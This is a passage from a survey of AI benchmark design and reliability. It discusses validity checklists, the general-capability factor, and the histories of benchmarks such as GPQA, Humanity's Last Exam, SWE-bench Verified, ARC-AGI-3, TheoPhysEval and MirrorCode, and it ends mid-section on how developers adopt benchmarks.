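The second and seventh recommendations are the most useful for interpreting a gap between two models' scores. If a reasoning benchmark requires background facts, the builder can test each model on those facts alone and adjust the scores. If most of the weaker model's errors are badly formatted answers, the gap is weak evidence of a difference in reasoning. The third recommendation concerns how far a result generalizes. Competition problems written for people without calculators have convenient numbers, so success on them doesn't predict success on problems with awkward numbers.

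Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K as a worked example and call it generally valid for school mathematics. They are less sure of its builders' suggestion that it measures logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### BetterBench and its 46 practices

An earlier checklist, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), goes well beyond validity to cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Its 46 good practices come from published advice and interviews with more than 20 people who build, use or regulate AI. A benchmark gets 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each practice.

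Many of the practices, such as adding a quick-start guide or naming a contact person, make a benchmark easier to use but have no effect on whether it separates models. Those that do bear on separation include:

- stating the lowest and highest attainable scores, and the scores of people and of random guessing;
- dealing with sensitivity to the wording of prompts;
- validating the automatic grader;
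- marking or encrypting the items so that developers can keep them out of training data;
- reporting the statistical significance of results.

The 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed did badly on the last of these, averaging 5.62 points out of 15. Fourteen of them reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

The 46 criteria omit two considerations that matter even more for separating models: whether a benchmark can reliably detect a 1% improvement, and whether it resists attempts to raise the score without raising the ability. Reuel and colleagues discuss both but don't score them, because these qualities depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. They also leave construct validity to experts in each subject.

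A high BetterBench score is no evidence that a benchmark ranks models well. MMLU scored lowest of the 24 benchmarks assessed, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Yet in the same year *AutoBencher* reported that MMLU separated the models of the time well. BetterBench also weights all practices equally, so commenting the code counts as much as reporting error bars.

### The general factor and "Claudiness"

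Desai and colleagues could barely separate reasoning from knowledge in models' scores, and scores from stronger models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal-component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains.

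The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. It therefore amounts to a general factor, meaning a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others.

The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative ones to video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". A benchmark of agent tasks may thus favour one developer's models over others of equal general capability. Claude's lead on such tasks can be real, since Anthropic concentrated on them, but it does not show that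 Claude is more capable in general.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. A better test would be to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general factor. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data.

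The general factor also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of its general ability, with variance *G* across models, and a part specific to that benchmark, with variance *U*. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks is

$$r = \frac{G}{G+U}$$

When old and new models are mixed, *G* might be nine times *U*, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Frontier models are much closer together. If their general ability varies only a third as widely, *G* falls to a ninth and the correlation drops to 0.5. A benchmark can therefore appear to reproduce the known ranking across all models but still order the best ones differently.

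If a new benchmark repeats the known ranking of models at the frontier too, it adds little information about which models are better at which skills. It may still be worth having if older benchmarks have saturated and it can still measure general capability at higher levels. Its builder should then present it as a harder test of general capability, not of a separate skill.

### Novelty as a requirement

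*AutoBencher* makes disagreement with existing benchmarks an explicit goal, alongside difficulty, separation and the importance of the topic. The method predicts models' scores on a new benchmark by regression on their scores on older ones. If *v* stands for the actual scores and *v̂* for the predicted ones, then

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(v, \hat v)$$

MMLU added little by this standard, because its ranking of models correlated at 0.94 with those of earlier benchmarks such as ARC. *AutoBencher*'s generated datasets did reveal unexpected weaknesses. Gemini Pro was among the strongest models on existing history tests, but it did worse than some 7-billion-parameter models on questions about Fordism and the Permian extinction.

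A benchmark can have high novelty without measuring anything new. One that ranked models by coin flips would have a novelty of about 1, and wrong answer keys also raise novelty. If 64% of the variance in models' scores on a new benchmark is real and the rest is chance, its correlation with a perfectly accurate older test of exactly the same ability can be only about √0.64, or 0.8, which looks like a novelty of 0.2. Builders can check for this by splitting the new benchmark into two halves and comparing the rankings they produce. If the rankings don't match, the new ranking is probably noise.

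The formula can also understate novelty. With five frontier models, a regression on four older benchmarks can generally fit any set of scores exactly, so novelty comes out as zero whatever the new benchmark measures. The calculation needs many more models than older benchmarks, so it works better for the whole field than for frontier models alone.

A benchmark can be novel and still have convergent validity if its scores agree with those from tests of the same ability and differ from those of other tests, as P's did in the invented example. If no earlier test of the ability exists for comparison, the builder needs other evidence, such as whether people who are good at the real task also score well.

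### Hardt's case for rankings

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) recounts common complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that results transfer poorly to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway, because their rankings hold up even where their scores don't.

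In image recognition, CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, ranks popular models much as the far larger ImageNet does, and ImageNet's ranking carries over to many other datasets. The ranking was the same even when researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Accuracy, by contrast, changes even between similar datasets. On this view, a benchmark can still be trusted to show which of two models is better, even though a score of 80% may mean little by itself.

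Hardt doesn't think this carries over automatically to language models. The ImageNet models all had the same training data, whereas language models have trained on different amounts of material relevant to a given test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences may explain why one model family appears superior to another. Combining many tasks in one ranking is another weakness, because adding weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models.

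The proposed remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The models as released ranked quite differently on different benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way. After each model had trained on each benchmark's practice data, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the general factor's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%.

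This shared ranking seems to reflect something the models already had, rather than an effect of the extra training. Among models without instruction tuning, those that predicted ordinary text better before the extra training also tended to rank higher after it (τ of 0.78).

The result may not apply to frontier models. The models studied had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, a range so wide that we should expect a strong general factor. Evaluators also need practice data, which many newer benchmarks lack, and must be able to train the models, which some companies don't let outsiders do. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for practice data by using reinforcement learning at test time, and makes the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree much more closely, but evaluators would still have to be able to train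 the models.

When reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models alike, Desai and colleagues doubt that the two labels refer to different abilities. Zhang and colleagues see similar agreement across subjects after equal training as a success, because a ranking from one task then holds for others. Someone choosing a base model to adapt can rely on that ranking without knowing exactly what each benchmark measures, but anyone asking whether a model is less biased, or better at reasoning in particular, needs to know.

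They also differ over how to treat the effects of training. Zhang and colleagues say that extra practice on a type of task distorts comparisons of what models could achieve, so they equalise it. They accept that testing models as released is the right way to judge whether those models are ready to use. If Claude's lead on agent tasks comes from such practice, equal training might remove it, but a company that wants an agent today would still be right to take that lead into account.

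## Histories of individual benchmarks, from GPQA to ARC-AGI-3

Most surveys and experiments examine one property of a benchmark at a time. The history of a single benchmark shows the combined effect of item difficulty, answer key quality and the way developers run their models, and sometimes shows which mattered most. The six benchmarks discussed here were released or developed between 2023 and 2026 and use very different methods to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

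### GPQA

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how well other people answered them. People with a PhD in the question's field, or working towards one, got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would yield 25%. The 31-point gap is good evidence that GPQA is a valid test of expertise in these subjects.

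GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that evaluators mostly use, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The selection was based on human answers, so it didn't handicap any model. But the checkers' answers can't be used to calculate a human score for Diamond, because both experts got every question right by design. The experts' 65% is a score on the full set, so comparing it with a model's Diamond score gives only a rough idea of whether the model has overtaken experts.

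GPT-4, the best model when GPQA launched in late 2023, scored 39%. Within roughly a year, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had passed the expert range, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Burnham of Epoch AI dates saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after release. GPQA scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, but Burnham recalls that the benchmark did not saturate completely at that point, unlike some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks.

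The date of saturation depends on which models are compared. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that the five models with the highest SWE-bench scores in spring 2026 were 9.1 points apart on GPQA but only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench, and concluded that GPQA still separated frontier models. However, choosing models for their high SWE-bench scores narrows the gap on SWE-bench but not on GPQA. The five best models on GPQA would have been closer together on that benchmark. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, listed GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

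People also disagreed about what a high score meant. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer such questions to change the economy far more than it had by the time models reached 50%. Burnham answers that a high GPQA score shows a model can solve other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, and that the benchmark never tested the rest of a scientist's work. Burnham also attributes the benchmark's long life to the money and effort spent on checking its questions. GPQA's history is equally consistent with that explanation and with the questions happening to be at the right level for the models of the next two years.

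### Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA's builders used people to decide which questions were hard enough, while the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used models for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail. About 13,000 questions passed, and expert review reduced these to 2,500. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all scored below 10%. These models had also helped to screen the questions, so selection accounts for part of their low scores.

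This kind of filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because models' answers rarely match a wrong key. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, for instance, those 2,100 questions could make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed the filter.

The expert reviewers were then supposed to find the errors, but their instructions didn't require them to verify an answer fully if that would take more than about five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the literature, and independent experts judged the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller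 set of vetted questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

Phan and colleagues ran their own checks in reply and estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole exam and 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. With one expert per question, the second figure rises to 25%, close to the auditors' result. Some of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Even the lowest figure matters for a ranking, since 15.4% of 2,500 questions is 385, and a model that answers correctly loses the mark wherever the key is wrong. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, warn that these questions can distort comparisons between models.

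Despite the errors, developers kept using the exam, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam's owners later produced a revised version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond on 27 October 2026, when the scores were as follows.

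| Model | Whole exam | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from an open-weights developer, scored 37%, so HLE-Diamond separates it from the leaders by a wide margin. The order of the two leaders is less certain, because their 4-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors by the unpaired formula, just short of the usual threshold for significance. An item-by-item comparison would probably find a significant difference. The two models tied on the reasoning half and differed only on the knowledge half, so the size of the gap depends on the owners' decision to give knowledge half of the marks.

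The exam's history shows that a benchmark built by filtering can remain useful for well over a year. But because the checking was left until later, for most of that time nobody could say exactly how many of the points separating two models came from faulty questions. Repairing the questions does not make the answers secret again, and the questions in HLE-Diamond are public.

### SWE-bench Verified

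OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems in an older benchmark, SWE-bench. It had software developers check tasks from the original for vague problem descriptions and unfair tests, and published 500 that passed. Models already scored up to 49% by October 2024, so the benchmark was useful from the start, with no period in which every model failed. By February 2026, its leaderboard had 173 entries.

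By then the best scores had nearly stopped rising, and OpenAI's audit had traced many of the remaining failures to faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, since the projects and their histories are public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, but they continued to rise.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* found a 1.3-point spread among the top five models, or six to seven tasks out of 500. Liu and colleagues' analysis of older entries suggests that two leading agents must typically differ by about 16 tasks for the difference to be statistically significant.

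OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 59% of the tasks it audited, which amounts to about 16% of all the tasks. Filtering concentrates errors in the same way, but here it happened without a filter, because the faulty tasks made up more of the unsolved tasks as models learned to solve the sound ones. The developers who checked the tasks in 2024 were probably at a disadvantage, because a test that is too strict is hard to spot until somebody submits a correct solution that it rejects. A benchmark of this kind needs another audit when models get good at it, however carefully people checked it at the start.

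No single benchmark has taken its place, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The coding part of Artificial Analysis' index now consists of FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and has 132 private tasks from open-source projects. Tests and a model applying a written rubric judge whether each solution is good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. A solution that fails any essential check scores zero. This design deals with memorised fixes and narrow tests, but the model that applies the rubric is another possible source of error.

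FrontierCode's small size also limits which models it can separate. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, and three other models from OpenAI and Anthropic had 42%. That 4-point lead could easily be chance, because with 132 tasks the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 6 points for single runs, and Artificial Analysis' three runs per task reduce it only somewhat. The best model with downloadable weights, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was clearly behind, 18 points below the leader. FrontierCode can therefore separate tiers of models, which SWE-bench Verified no longer does, but it cannot identify the best coding model.

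### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games, and a model has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation's in-house studio built 135 of these games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that knowledge of the world gives no advantage. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level.

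The Foundation published 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private. The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles, and in ARC-AGI-2 the public puzzles outnumbered the private ones by about ten to one. In both benchmarks, the public and private puzzles were so similar that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of generated puzzles like them. The Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour scheme. In ARC-AGI-3, the private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

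The scoring rule rewards efficiency as well as success. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap to stop one lucky exploit from dominating the average. The human baseline is roughly the median of the people who finished the level. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

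| Actions the model needs | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| As many as the human baseline | 100% |
| 10% more | 83% |
| 20% more | 69% |
| 50% more | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

The Foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so a model that slowly finished every level could still score as little as 4%. The scoring is this strict partly because a program can get through some levels by systematic trial and error. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a simple search program that keeps a map of the states it has visited. On a preview version with six games, the program solved a median of 30 of 52 levels with no training and no language model, and did far better than agents built on frontier models.

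When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The benchmark had almost all of its range above their scores, but it could not rank these models. A score of 0.5% on the 55 private games used for commercial models is equivalent to full marks on about a quarter of one game.

Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports these scores in two posts from November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

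The history of ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a very low score at launch does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long. It is weaker evidence about how models learned to do so well, because a developer can still train models on its own games of the same general kind.

### How the harness changes the order

GPT-6.2 Astra trails Fable 5.2 by almost 9 points when both use the standard harness, but its score in an adapted harness is 21 points above Fable 5.2's standard score. Comparing only the highest published score for each model would therefore put Astra first because of the harness. Finding out which model is better with full support would require running Fable 5.2 in a harness adapted for it too.

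Even in the standard harness, the order is uncertain. With 55 games, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 8 points, but it is probably smaller because models earn partial scores and both play the same games. The squared scoring rule also magnifies small differences. If each model finished every level and exceeded the human baseline's action count by the same percentage each time, scores of 79% and 70.3% would mean that Fable 5.2 used about 12% more actions than the baseline and GPT-6.2 Astra about 19% more.

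A harness can help a model greatly on one game and not at all on another. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, so it could read the screen and control the game once somebody had supplied a suitable strategy. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the help did not carry over.

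The Foundation concludes that scores from harnesses designed for the benchmark mostly reflect the intelligence of the designers. Its official leaderboard, as described at launch, therefore gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, while a separate community leaderboard accepts self-reported scores from any harness. However, a company may run its own tools behind the interface through which outsiders reach its model, and the Foundation can't see them. The Foundation also expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to be built into the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. The boundary between model and harness is therefore likely to keep moving, and scores from different years may not measure the same thing.

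There is also a good case for letting developers use their own harnesses. People who buy a coding agent use the model and its harness together, and a standard harness may handicap a model trained to work with a different one. The harness affects scores outside games too. In Epoch AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, changing it moved one model's score by up to 15%. Developers' own harnesses are the better choice for someone deciding what to buy, though a common harness gives a cleaner comparison of the models.

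The budget is also part of the harness, and it can change how model tiers rank. In Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest setting, which costs about a tenth as much per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scores 36 at its highest setting, about level with Opus at its lowest. A ranking that doesn't state the effort setting can therefore be misleading.

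### TheoPhysEval

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of that were relevant to current research and had a definite, unpublished answer. They were not trying to defeat current models, and they kept problems even if agents could solve them. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers, for instance by moving it from five dimensions to four, so that nobody could look up or guess the new answer. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer.

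To avoid using a model as grader, Chandra and colleagues converted symbolic answers into numbers by specifying values for the physical quantities in each problem. They then compared the agents' results with the answer key. Five agents attempted all 50 problems, once with web access and once without.

| Model and harness | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
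| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

The best agents were thus already close to the benchmark's ceiling when it appeared in October 2026. No agent solved the remaining problem, which requires finding an equation that produces a given curve and reading the question a little loosely. With web access, GPT-6-Astra solved every problem that Claude Opus 5.5 solved and three more. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.25 for three disagreements that all favour one model, so the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

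The benchmark separates agents much better lower in the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only three problems that any agent solved. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash had solved all three, Opus would still have solved 15 problems that Flash missed, which gives a *p*-value below 0.01. A benchmark that the frontier has saturated can still show that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper type of model, is well behind. This benchmark can't rank the two weakest agents, which changed places when they lost web access. GLM did worse with the web than without it largely because it made an early sign error in a group of linked problems and the error spread to the others, so those problems are not independent evidence.

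The marking needed almost as much attention as the problems. GPT-6-Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes than it had. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each of these cases the model's answer was right. They also found two questions that left a convention unspecified, and changed the answer key to accept the alternatives that agents had used. Without these corrections, the top score would have been several points lower, and errors in the answer key would have looked like room for models to improve.

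If the experts re-examine a solution only when the best model disagrees with it, they will miss errors that the model shares. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors a little more likely. It also means that the answers, though unpublished, were not completely inaccessible to AI companies.

TheoPhysEval shows that frontier agents can do well-defined research calculations reliably and, for GPT-6-Astra, at an average cost below three dollars each. The paper stresses that choosing a worthwhile question and turning it into a calculation are separate skills, which the benchmark does not test. The benchmark was too easy from the start for ranking the best agents, because it was designed to represent ordinary research problems rather than to include only those that models fail.

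### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode so that they could make tasks harder without inventing a new kind of task. A model receives a command-line program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The set-up resembles ProgramBench's. Adamczewski, who led the work, explains in an Epoch AI podcast that the original can be a ten-line utility or, in principle, a system with tens of millions of lines. The model can check its progress at any time by comparing its program's output with the original's.

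Adamczewski expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks while he was still developing it. By the time of the podcast, before the benchmark's release, the best models could reproduce a program of about 16,000 lines that converts CommonMark text into web pages. Adamczewski guesses that reproducing it would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI, but calls the estimate extremely speculative. The models had not completed the largest tasks, of around 100,000 lines, within a budget of about a billion tokens. Adamczewski thought it more likely than not that a larger budget would be enough.

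Because program size was adjustable, the team could respond to rapid progress by choosing bigger programs, which a fixed exam would not have allowed. But a larger program isn't necessarily harder in proportion to its size, because much of it may consist of small parts that a model can write one at a time. METR faces the same difficulty when it extends its time horizons. Larger tasks also cost more to run, so evaluators can afford fewer of them, and with few tasks the benchmark can detect only large differences between models. If a model fails the largest programs only because it runs out of tokens, its score reflects the token budget as much as the model's ability.

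A high score on MirrorCode would support a fairly narrow claim, because the original program fully specifies what the new one should do, while programmers in ordinary jobs often have to find out what their users want. Burnham still considers the result practically useful, because it indicates how large a program a model can build from a complete specification.

### What the six cases have in common

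Expert effort did not reliably keep a benchmark useful for long. Specialists wrote both GPQA and TheoPhysEval with great care, but GPQA separated frontier models for about two years and TheoPhysEval barely did so. This is mainly because TheoPhysEval came later, when models could already do most of what a specialist can put into a question with a checkable answer. The experts' work did make the answer keys more trustworthy. Humanity's Last Exam, which had short reviews, offered a similar key only after a public dispute and a revision.

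Few benchmarks have adjustable difficulty. MirrorCode's builders can create a new task from a larger program. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, needs a studio to design each new game and people to test it, and the owners of an exam have to find more experts. But MirrorCode's early tasks show that builders can still misjudge the difficulty, so being able to raise it helps only if they keep testing new models and have larger tasks ready.

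As models solved the sound items on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and TheoPhysEval, wrong answer keys or tests made up a growing share of the remaining failures. Checking the best model's answers that were marked wrong is therefore one of the easiest ways to find out whether a benchmark has any headroom left. ARC-AGI-3 and MirrorCode largely avoid this problem because the game or the original program determines what is correct. However, the choice of harness, scoring rule and budget can decide which model ranks first on them.

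These lessons come from famous benchmarks, which are a selected sample. GPQA is a popular example of durability partly because it remained useful after reasoning models arrived, while few people remember the mathematics benchmarks that didn't. Only about half of the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' much larger collection had results from three or more dates, and some of the rest may have had equally careful experts. Estimating how much expert checking or adjustable difficulty helps requires also counting the benchmarks that had them and still failed. Such failures often leave no public record, and the early MirrorCode tasks are known mainly because Adamczewski happened to mention them.

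## How AI developers come to use a benchmark

A benchmark can separate models well and still have little influence if AI developers never run it. Benchmark builders usually start with a paper or blog post, sometimes present the work at a conference, release code and data, and open a leaderboard. Then a prominent model does well on the benchmark, and other developers start to include it in their model reports, the documents that accompany a new release. The evidence on how this happens is mainly advice from successful builders and counts of the benchmarks in developers' reports.

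### From publication to routine reporting

A benchmark doesn't have to be published at a conference for developers to use it. Zhu and colleagues, whose Benchmark Health Index draws on developers' reports, give usage counts for ten benchmarks and cite eight of them as preprints or datasets. One of the eight, AIME 2025, is a mathematics competition for American school pupils and wasn't designed for AI. Five of the ten are OpenAI benchmarks or build on one: GSM8K, HumanEval, SimpleQA (short factual questions), BrowseComp (difficult web searches) and GDPval (professional work tasks). A developer that builds its own benchmark can report scores on it from the first day, without persuading anyone else to use it.

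The main specialised venue for benchmark papers is the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither acceptance there nor use by leading developers guarantees that a benchmark's tasks are sound. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which they took from the track's 2025 papers and five recent model reports. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. These rates are rough, because on three benchmarks with known faults, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings exactly matched a fault that people had confirmed, although the lists of confirmed faults were incomplete.

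Public code matters because researchers avoid benchmarks that are awkward to run. Chen (2026), in *The Art and Science of Benchmarking Agents*, advises builders to treat researchers as the users of a product, who need to plug in models, add tasks and reuse the results for training. Chen's examples are HELM, which runs many tests in one modular harness, and Harbor, a harness released with Terminal-Bench 2.0 that many agent teams now use. A team that already has such a harness can add another compatible benchmark with little work. BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of tasks, was harder to run. According to Wei, some of its tasks required the probabilities a model assigns to answers and others required written answers, so researchers had to maintain two set-ups.

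The next step is a first prominent result. Wei observes that researchers used each of the successful benchmarks to claim a victory in a major paper. The victories were for the language model BERT on GLUE, OpenAI's programming model Codex on HumanEval, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, on GSM8K. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts how OpenAI used FrontierMath to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024.

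Once developers have adopted a benchmark, habit helps keep it in use. To compare its new model with competitors' models, a developer needs a benchmark on which those competitors have already published scores. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval the most popular general-purpose benchmark in major new releases, more than a year after its publication in September 2025. They also consider it inadequate for today's agents, though they were launching a rival benchmark.

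### Wei's seven mistakes

Jason Wei, who has built benchmarks at Google and OpenAI, calls a benchmark successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. Wei thinks most unsuccessful benchmarks have at least one of seven flaws.

| Mistake | Wei's reason or example |
|---|---|
| Too few items | Scores fluctuate during training; a benchmark should have at least 1,000 items |
| Poor-quality items | Researchers lose trust, as Wei did with Natural Questions |
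| Too complicated | The first version of HELM had too many metrics; every great benchmark has a single-number score |
| Too much work to run | BIG-Bench |
| Tasks without clear significance | Recommending films or closing brackets, in BIG-Bench Hard |
| Incorrect grading | Researchers who disagree with how it graded their model may abandon the benchmark |
| Early saturation | GLUE and SuperGLUE |

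Wei also recommends promoting a benchmark. Builders can offer to run it on other teams' models, because a team whose model does well will like the benchmark and promote it. Builders can also win over managers, who will then ask their staff to run it. When Wei created MGSM, the translated mathematics problems, a collaborator from another team at Google helped it gain some popularity there. But a benchmark's subject limits how popular it can become. Wei's benchmark of tissue images got only 40 citations, nearly all from specialists.

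Some benchmarks have succeeded despite these mistakes. Wei counts GLUE as a success although it saturated early, and notes that the developers of Claude, Gemini and Llama all used BIG-Bench Hard. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a score of 90% in a single run has a standard error of 5.5 points. Yet developers reported it for 61 of the 117 models that Zhu and colleagues studied, more than any other benchmark in their table of ten. Two advantages may have outweighed its small size. Its answers are whole numbers, which are easy to grade, and most people understand what it means to do well in a mathematics competition.

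### Advice from Hendrycks, Woodside and Snorkel

In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who led the creation of MMLU, and Thomas Woodside argue that a benchmark's chance of success is the product of its chances of meeting each condition for success. If a benchmark must pass six tests, such as ease of use, low cost and relevance to a real problem, and has an 80% chance of passing each, it has a 26% chance of passing all six. If one of those chances is only 10%, the overall chance falls to 3%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why builders should fix a benchmark's worst feature before improving the others.

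Hendrycks and Woodside recommend a standard metric, a clear floor and ceiling, clean code, and grading that needs no human judges. They warn that some companies ban common software packages for security reasons. The first paper should include a simple baseline and a better method, so researchers can see that progress is possible.

They also want enough items to detect a 1% improvement reliably, and they estimate that this takes a few thousand. The paired formula gives about 3,100 items for two versions of a model that disagree on only 4% of them, so a few thousand is enough in that case, but not for two models that disagree on a fifth of the items.

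Vincent Chen's advice draws on reviews of more than 120 applications to a $3 million grant programme at Snorkel AI. Snorkel AI's *The Art and Science of Building AI Benchmarks That Shape the Field* (2026) reports that the count had passed 150 by June 2026. Chen thinks influential benchmarks are based on a bet about which ability will matter next. Terminal-Bench, for example, was based on the bet that agents would use the command line for general computer work as well as programming. A good benchmark also gives other researchers something to extend, as SWE-bench did with its Verified, Multilingual and Multimodal versions.

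Snorkel AI sells datasets and training environments, so it has a commercial interest in benchmarks that create demand for them. In November 2026, Snorkel reported training a Qwen model on 1,105 professional tasks from its own "GDPval+" series. The model's score on a set of tasks from OpenAI's GDPval rose from 31.9% to 40.7%. As a benchmark becomes more popular, companies have more reason to produce training material that resembles it.

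### What successful builders cannot prove

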